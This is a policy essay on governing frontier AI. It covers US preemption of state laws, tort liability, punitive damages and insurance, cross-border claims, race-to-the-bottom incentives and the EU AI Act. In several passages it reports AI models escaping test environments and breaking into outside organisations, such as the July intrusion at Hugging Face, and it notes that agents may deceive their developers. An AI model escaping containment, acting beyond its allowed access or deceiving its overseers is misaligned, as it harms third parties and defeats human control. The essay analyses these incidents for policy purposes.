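Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, as The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) explains. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws, and made some federal broadband money conditional on states holding back from regulating AI. The list came out in March and singled out laws in California, New York and Colorado.

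An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes Congress or a court, and companies have to obey the state laws in the meantime. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally burdens trade between the states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens even though nearly all the pig farms were in other states.

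The administration has had more success with persuasion. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and former Google salesman, introduced a bill to require frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill used the same computing threshold as California's law, capped fines at $1 million, and passed a state House committee unanimously. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Officials suggested no changes that would make it acceptable, and the bill died.

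The Utah letter makes it harder to believe that the White House objects only to badly written or conflicting laws. Fiefia's bill contained few requirements that California didn't already have. Sacks had complained about Democratic states putting "woke ideology" into AI models, but Fiefia is a Republican, and the bill was about safety plans.

Preemption is also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. SB 53 is the only law in force in 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to any American government. Trump has a reason to keep it if he counts it among the existing laws that make new ones unnecessary. If he means federal law alone, he has to account for the fact that no federal law yet requires such reports.

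The White House could reasonably argue that disclosure laws produce paperwork and little safety, and that one national standard would end the patchwork of state laws it complains about. Some people who want strong rules also want them to be federal. But a national standard would itself be a new law, and Congress would have to decide what it requires. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill that would override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI and, in exchange, impose a federal duty of care on developers of high-risk systems. The White House framework of the same month asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard. If Congress overrode SB 53 and put nothing comparable in its place, a company in OpenAI's position would have fewer duties than it had before the July intrusion.

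## Whether lawsuits and damages can prevent large AI harms

A company with no legal duty to test its models may still test them if it fears paying damages for harm they cause. In the United States, that fear comes mainly from lawsuits under state law. Trump did not mention these lawsuits when he spoke of criminal and regulatory power, but they matter to his argument because a government that declines to regulate in advance needs another way to make companies careful.

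### How the threat of damages works

Suppose a company's hacking tests have a 2% chance each year of doing $500 million of damage to outsiders, and the company would have to pay for all of it. With these invented numbers, its expected bill is $10 million a year. A better-sealed test environment costs $3 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%, which lowers the expected bill by $7.5 million, so the company should pay for one. A second barrier costs another $4 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.1%, which lowers the expected bill by only another $2 million, so the company should do without it.

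A company that must pay for the harm it causes will spend on prevention up to the cost of the harm it expects to avoid. Officials then do not have to work out which safeguards are worth having. This is attractive for frontier AI because developers know much more about their models than any regulator does.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, builds on this idea in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Tort law lets people injured by civil wrongs sue for compensation. Weil argues that developers now create risks that other people bear, and that the direct remedy is to make the developers bear them. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until there was proper regulation.

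### What a claimant must prove

An injured person can sue under three main theories.

| Theory | What the claimant must prove | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm | Few settled standards exist for careful training or testing of a frontier model |
| Product liability | A product had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | Courts have usually treated software as a service |
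| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm, however careful the company was | Judges would have to add AI development to a short list that includes blasting with explosives |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described reasonable care as a calculation much like the one above, in which a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. In practice courts also look at what others in the industry do. Weil objects that a developer could then escape liability by following well-established practices, even though nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Under strict liability the developer would have a reason to invent better safeguards and to run dangerous tests less often.

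Product liability is partly strict. If a factory leaves a bolt out of a car, the injured driver does not have to show that anyone was careless. But most AI claims concern a bad design or a missing warning, and in many states the claimant then has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is much like showing that the maker was careless.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face would be an awkward case under all three theories. In a negligence suit, the warnings OpenAI missed would be good evidence of carelessness, and Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. However, American courts generally do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face's losses seem to consist largely of staff time. Product liability would fit badly because OpenAI never sold the models. Strict liability would fit best, if a court were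 willing to apply it.

### The chatbot cases

The American cases that have progressed furthest are about chatbots and suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, and Google, which had close business ties to Character Technologies. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with one of the app's characters. She sued for negligence, wrongful death, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

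In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeal court ruled on the judge's reasoning, so other courts are free to follow or reject it.

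The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. They argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises the filing).

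In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others, over their objection, and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

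Even if the families lose on that point, they could still win on a negligence claim, which does not require a product. They would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused the deaths. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes.

These cases are the best evidence that lawsuits change what AI companies do. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Neither company waited for a verdict. Regulators and journalists were pressing them too, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. But the harm in these cases is also the kind that liability handles best, because the victims are identifiable, the conversations are on record,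 and the companies can afford to pay.

### Suits to stop development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits asked the court to prevent a harm that had not happened yet. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or enjoyment. Their evidence includes warnings by the companies' executives about the end of civilisation and recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

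The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The plaintiffs face obstacles under California's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property. The state's supreme court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023 by accepting that a group can lose money when it diverts staff to fight the practice it is challenging. Judges may also decline a case under this law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy, as deciding whether to halt frontier AI would.

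The plaintiffs are asking a judge to regulate in advance, not to award damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under this law. Courts sometimes act before harm occurs. In April 2026, after a woman said her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That judge had to consider one account and one identifiable danger, whereas a judge in the November case would have to decide how safe every future model must be, with no technical staff and only the evidence the two sides choose to present.

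Some state governments want narrower orders. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, Claims Journal reported. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa's claim is the closest of these to the conduct behind the July intrusion.

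### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a claimant awarded full damages can collect only what the company's assets and insurance cover. Economists call a company judgment-proof when these are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's models have a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, and that the company could pay at most $500 billion in damages. The expected harm is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion a year. The company's expected liability is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year. A safeguard that eliminated the risk for $10 billion a year would leave society $10 billion a year better off, but the company $5 billion a year worse off.

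The gap also distorts which safeguards a company prefers.

| Safeguard | Yearly saving in expected harm | Yearly saving in the company's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of disaster, to 0.5% | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Halve the size of the disaster, to $1 trillion | $10 billion | nothing |

If $1 trillion in damages would bankrupt a company, the threat of damages gives it no reason to keep the harm from reaching $2 trillion. Emergency shutdown systems and help for hospitals fixing their software mostly make a disaster smaller, so a company that couldn't pay the full damages would neglect them. The problem is worse for small developers. A start-up with $5 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing such a disaster would have an expected liability of only $50 million a year.

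Companies would have reasons to avoid disasters even without a law of damages, because their executives care about their reputations and families and don't want to go bankrupt. Those reasons therefore don't support relying on damages. Weil himself accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible.

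### Harms that nobody can trace or repair

It is harder to prove that a model caused a harm when a person carried it out. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That case involves one model and one user. Causation would be harder to prove if a terrorist built a biological weapon with help from three chatbots and a textbook. Each developer could say that the terrorist would have managed without its model, and each might be right. Courts have ways to handle harms with several causes, but the victims would first need to find out what the terrorist had asked the chatbots.

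When someone uses an open-weight model, there may be no record to find. The user can remove the safeguards and run the model on a private computer, and the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to make a weapon. He sees no way to hold it liable if the same release helped Chinese companies catch up, pushed OpenAI to hurry and so led to an accident there. He concludes that open models may need direct regulation.

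Damages also cannot make up for some harms. No court can put a price on an election result changed by disinformation and compensate each voter. If a disaster kills most people, there will be no court left to award damages.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the jury would add punitive damages for the risk of that greater harm.

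In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 claimants receives another $20 million. The company can pay this amount, but it could never pay $1 trillion.

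The idea is clever, and the July intrusion is close to the kind of warning shot Weil has in mind. But the punitive damages depend heavily on the probability of the larger harm, which nobody knows. Suppose a jury thought that OpenAI's test could have done $300 billion of harm. If it put the chance at 0.01%, the punitive damages would be $30 million. At 1%, they would be $3 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risk, and earlier, whereas a jury has at least seen how the system failed. That is a good reply to anyone who prefers regulation, but it doesn't make the award more predictable for the company, which has to decide on its safeguards before any trial.

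His example also works fully only if a successful lawsuit is certain. If such a system did provable, limited harm only one time in ten, the company's expected payment would be $200 million, a tenth of the risk it had created. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the times nobody sued.

American law makes awards that large difficult to win. As Weil acknowledges, claimants normally have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. He says that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. They could change the recklessness requirement, but the limits on size come partly from the federal Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times. In 2007 it held that a jury may not punish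 a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe. The proposal isn't hopeless, because the Court has sometimes allowed for harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but state legislatures can't remove the constitutional limits.

Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller harms without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a developer could stop its agents from attacking small targets that sue, but do nothing about the agents' willingness to deceive the developer. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed this was a problem. He would make the award depend on how closely preventing the smaller harm correlates with preventing the larger one, so the jury would have another number that is difficult to estimate.

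### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. He admits that this is partly regulation before any harm occurs. The advantage is that the insurer has its own money at stake and may be more cautious than the developer.

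The insurance industry is not big enough to close the whole gap, though. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers also have little past data for pricing an AI catastrophe. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which suggests they are reluctant to cover it. A requirement that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the July test.

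Even so, compulsory insurance could be useful for harms short of catastrophe. If a developer had to insure against $10 billion of harm, the insurer would want to see the developer's test environments first. Insurance does not replace the threat of being sued, because without that threat developers would have little to insure against. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) make this point in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a California working group on AI policy.

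US nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, which was $500 million per site in 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays into a shared fund, up to about $160 million per reactor. Together the two layers came to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do for the victims. After a serious accident, operators also give up many legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

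Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that a limit on liability makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent a catastrophe. The invented example above supports his argument. A $16 billion cap would reduce the expected liability for a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster from $5 billion to $160 million. Price-Anderson also works alongside a federal agency that licenses and inspects every reactor, so it is a poor precedent for relying on liability without regulation.

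The shared fund is a better idea than the cap. Each nuclear operator has a reason to care how its rivals run their plants because it helps pay for their accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect reactors. A similar fund might suit frontier AI because so few companies build it. If Anthropic had to help pay for the next escape from an OpenAI test environment, it would have a reason to care how OpenAI runs those environments. Congress could create such a fund without capping what the company at fault owes.

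### What lawmakers propose

In its March 2026 framework, the White House recommended that Congress avoid vague standards that could lead to "open-ended liability" and "excessive litigation" (Urwin, 2026, *Trump's AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation Over Regulation*). The recommendation appears in the part on protecting children, so it would be unfair to read it as opposition to all lawsuits against AI companies. A sensible reason for it is that a company may spend its money on lawyers instead of safeguards if it can't tell what would make it liable.

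Still, the request is in tension with the rest of the US position. The same framework opposes a new federal regulator, so prevention depends more on the threat of damages, which works best for large harms when the amount is open-ended. Congress could meet both concerns by defining precisely what a developer must do and leaving damages unlimited, but those requirements are most of what the White House doesn't want Congress to write.

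Some members of Congress want to expand liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would declare AI systems to be products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. That would settle the main question in the ChatGPT cases in the families' favour. The RISE Act, which Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about them. Weil and Arnold call such protections a risky bet while nobody knows how large the risks are. According to Swenson, Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Bills that expand liability may therefore get further in 2027, although Trump could veto them.

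States have tried other approaches. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people who were not using the model if the model did something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. Hugging Face was in the position of such a non-user in July.

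The European Union has already chosen to treat software, including AI, as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes software makers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. Unlike the old directive, the new one doesn't let countries cap a company's total liability.

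The directive would help a European family in the Raines' position, since it covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death. It would do less about the dangers that worry Amodei. Unless a country decides otherwise, a company can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence well suited to developers of frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and they can't be compensated for the loss of data they use for work. A European company that suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to rely on its own country's negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make such claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

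## Whether national law can govern a technology that crosses borders

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so American courts and police could deal with nearly everything that happened between them in July. Guterres's claim that AI and its risks do not stop at borders concerns harder cases and combines three problems. A system built in one country may hurt someone in another. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. And a government may weaken its safeguards because it fears falling behind a country with weaker ones. National law can address some of these problems much better than others.

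### A claim from Barbados

Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and shut down the records system of a hospital in Bridgetown, Barbados. Hospital staff then give a patient the wrong dose of a drug, and the patient suffers brain damage. The company has no office, staff or customers in Barbados.

The patient could sue in Barbados, where the court rules, like England's, let a judge authorise a claim against a foreign company when the damage happened in the country. The judge would probably apply Barbadian law. The company might argue that any carelessness took place in California. Under an old English rule that many Caribbean courts inherited, the patient might then have to show that the company's conduct was wrongful in both places. That requirement probably wouldn't defeat the claim, since both places recognise negligence.

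Collecting the money would be harder. If the company ignored the case, the patient would win a judgment, but the company would have nothing in Barbados to seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to enforce the judgment. California's courts enforce most foreign awards of money, but not if the foreign court lacked proper authority over the defendant. By American standards, a court usually has that authority only if the company aimed its business at the place where the court sits. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that a worker in New Jersey could not sue a British manufacturer there over a machine that had maimed his hand, because the manufacturer had not targeted New Jersey. An AI company whose agents picked the hospital by themselves could argue that it had not targeted Barbados.

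The patient could instead sue in California, where the courts clearly have authority over a company based there. The company would probably ask the judge to send the case to Barbados as the more convenient place. This worked for a Californian maker of heart valves in 1991, when the state's supreme court sent Norwegian and Swedish patients home to sue, but the maker had to agree to face the claims in Scandinavia and pay any final judgment. On similar terms, the Barbadian patient could sue at home, and the company would have to pay if it lost.

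National law does offer foreign victims a route to compensation, although it is slow and needs lawyers in two countries. Congress could shorten it by guaranteeing those victims a hearing in American courts. A treaty could also shorten it. The United States has already joined one for nuclear accidents, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which settles in advance which country's courts hear the claims, requires other members to enforce the judgments and adds an international fund. A similar treaty for AI would not give any international body control over how American companies build their models.

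None of this helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. In September and October 2026, someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker combined a Chinese hacking tool with two Chinese AI models and an American one, Grok (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

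By early October the police had not identified anyone. If the attacker is a Chinese citizen living in China, Chinese law forbids sending them to South Korea for trial. South Korea can strengthen its banks' defences by itself, but it needs help from other governments to find and punish the attacker. That help could come through ordinary police cooperation, so the case supports Guterres's claim about borders better than it supports a new framework for AI.

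### The race to the bottom as a game

Guterres said common guardrails were needed to avoid a race to the bottom that could end in a "gigantic disaster", Slodkowski reported. A simple game shows when such a race happens. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to keep their AI safeguards or cut them, and three amounts matter each year:

- *c* is what a country saves by cutting its safeguards
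- *a* is the advantage it takes from its rival if it cuts and the rival does not
- *d* is the expected damage that one country's unsafe AI does to each of the two countries.

The results below are in billions of dollars, with the American result first, and use invented values of $2 billion for *c*, $6 billion for *a* and $5 billion for *d*.

| | China keeps safeguards | China cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
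| United States keeps safeguards | 0, 0 | −11, +3 |
| United States cuts safeguards | +3, −11 | −8, −8 |

If China keeps its safeguards, the United States gains $3 billion a year by cutting its own, instead of breaking even. If China cuts, the United States still does better by cutting, because it loses $8 billion a year instead of $11 billion. China faces the same choice, so both cut and each loses $8 billion a year, although both would have broken even if they had kept their safeguards. Barbados has no part in either decision, but it could suffer damage from both countries.

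A country cuts its safeguards whenever the advantage (*a*) plus the savings (*c*) exceeds the damage it does to itself (*d*). It ignores the damage to everyone else. If *d* rose to $9 billion, cutting alone would lose the United States $1 billion, and both countries would keep their safeguards without any agreement. The same would happen if *a* fell to $2 billion. If *d* were below $1 billion, both would gain from cutting, because the safeguards would cost more than they were worth. A government can therefore believe that countries are competing in this way and still not need a treaty, if it fears its own companies' accidents enough.

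A bare promise to keep safeguards changes none of these numbers. An agreement works if it makes cheating expensive. In this example, cutting is worth $3 billion more than keeping, so the expected penalty has to exceed that. If a cheat would lose $10 billion in trade, the other side needs a better than 30% chance of catching it. (Whether it could catch it is the subject of the next section.)

Two governments that face this choice every year might hold back even without a penalty clause, if both are patient and each can see what the other is doing. A country that cuts first gains $3 billion this year, but if its rival then cuts too, both lose $8 billion in every later year.

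Penalties stop working as a deterrent if a country can win the AI race permanently. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins the race wins. If a permanent lead were worth $500 billion, a one in two chance of getting caught would deter a country only if the penalty were nearly $1 trillion. But Trump also said that the United States leads "by a lot". A country with a large, secure lead gains less by cutting its safeguards, so his second statement implies a weaker incentive to cut them than his first.

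The game also describes competition between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic may each weaken safeguards because they fear the other, but Congress can easily address this by passing a law that binds both at once. An international agreement is needed only for the race between countries.

### What happened in other fields

Economists and political scientists have looked for races to the bottom in several fields, with mixed results. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), David Konisky found that American states enforcing federal pollution laws responded to the states they competed with for investment, tightening enforcement as well as relaxing it. Stricter rules can also spread. After California set tough limits on car exhaust, manufacturers built cleaner cars to sell there and other states adopted its standards. David Vogel called this pattern the "California effect"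 in *Trading Up* (1995).

The evidence on labour is worse. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, studied 135 countries and found that each tended to weaken its labour standards when others did. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws. Corporate tax comes closest to a textbook race to the bottom. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, attributed much of the fall in rich countries' rates to competition, which increased as governments eased limits on moving money abroad.

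Companies can move profits easily, but a carmaker has to meet California's rules to sell cars there. Frontier AI partly resembles both cases. A company can't easily move a giant data centre, but a government worried about China mainly fears losing a military and economic lead, not seeing its companies leave. None of these studies involves stakes that large. They do give a reason to watch enforcement as well as legislation, because a government can quietly stop applying a safety law that it would be embarrassed to repeal.

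China's experience is a test of the claim that regulating AI helps a country's rivals win. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that Chinese AI companies grew rapidly after Beijing regulated AI. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, a stronger duty than any in American federal law. DeepSeek became world-famous in January 2025 while those rules were in force.

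This is good evidence against the idea that any binding rule severely harms an industry, though Chinese companies might have grown faster without the rules. The rules are also largely about political content, so they provide little evidence of how hard it would be for developers to prove that a model can't escape from a test.

China's own record also offers some evidence of the race. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that policy has swung between control and growth as Beijing's view of its technological and economic position changed. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, a draft rule made companies responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate. Under the final version that July, they only had to take effective measures to improve the data. Beijing saw China as behind and had softened the rule without dropping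 it.

American policy moved in the other direction in 2026. The administration had at first cited competition with China as a reason not to restrict the leading companies, but its officials became more worried after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. In the order that followed, the administration asked for 30 days of voluntary oversight before release, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* In the terms of the game, the officials' estimate of *d* had risen, while the rivalry with China was as strong in June as it had been in March.

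### How much of the frontier American law can reach

AI models cross borders easily, but they are trained in data centres that stay in one place, mostly in the United States. This is the best argument for national law. If Congress required every frontier developer to secure its test environments, the rule would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI without an international agreement.

The location and ownership of computing capacity give a rough measure of how far a country's law can reach over AI. The research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. In *Geopolitics of AI*, it found that 72% of the computing capacity ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end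 of 2025, some of it outside the United States.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out how many of Huawei's chips it could run. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The likely range is 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure is only about 12% of Colossus 2. They expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

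The gap should last for a while because Nvidia also makes about 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* They think American export controls are a large part of the reason. The same controls give the United States influence over other countries. Xinhua reported that participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. These pools would probably depend on chips that the United States can refuse to export.

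Even US control over advanced chips depends on other countries. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together hold 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to a Commerce Department figure in American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so American controls on chipmaking need Dutch consent. Enforcement also depends on other countries. Epoch AI estimated, with a wide range, that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing capacity through 2025. It also found trade records consistent with $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia, which Malaysian customs officers would have to help stop. The United States therefore already relies on international cooperation to control AI, but with partners it chooses and outside the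 UN.

Dan Wang wrote in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, but that its leading companies are only six to nine months ahead in what their models can do. A strict American rule could therefore keep a dangerous ability from the public for less than a year before a Chinese developer published a model that had it.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two months earlier, an American frontier developer had found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months before that. Anyone can remove the safeguards from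 Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its list of restricted foreign companies, which limits what Americans can sell to it but doesn't stop it from giving its models away.

Many American companies use Chinese AI models. The models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Both are subject to American law, so Congress could order them to stop using the models, though DoorDash said that replacing one could take six months. But the committees pointed out that a model is hard to trace once someone has renamed it and built it into another product. A criminal in a third country would also ignore the order.

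The committees have a political purpose, and the everyday uses they describe do not show that Chinese models have hurt anyone. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The report is most useful as evidence of how fast published models spread. Once a model has spread, neither a treaty nor a statute can recall the copies. Only China's government can act before Zhipu publishes its next model, and it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models for its own reasons.

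American law could still slow the spread. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from using false accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. If so, requiring American developers to detect and block such accounts would delay Chinese models. This is an argument for new domestic law, which weakens the view that existing law is enough.

### The European Union's law

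The European Union's AI Act is binding law in 27 countries and applies to any company that offers a model there, wherever it trained the model. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built their models, give information to businesses that build on those models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The law adds duties for models that could pose "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models of this size.

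The Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and restrict the model or remove it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

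The summer's break-ins became the first test. OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had got into three outside organisations, voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, the office asked developers whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

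The European Commission may not have a strong case against OpenAI under the EU AI Act. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the models that attacked Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could argue the incidents exposed a failure of risk assessment, which would be easier to show for a model already on sale in Europe. Lawyers have questioned whether the act reaches that far. If they are right, the strictest AI law in force in any Western market has the same gap as American export law, because the duties in both mostly begin when a company offers its model to someone else.

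Even so, the act shows that a government can bind foreign AI companies without their own government's agreement. American courts don't normally enforce foreign fines, but the Commission has little need for their help, because OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep selling to a market of 450 million people. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so if it threatened to ban a model, the lost sales might be too small to matter to the developer. Mottley's idea of setting conditions on sale is therefore much weaker for one small island than for a group of countries acting together. The EU's own power comes from being such a group, formed by treaty.

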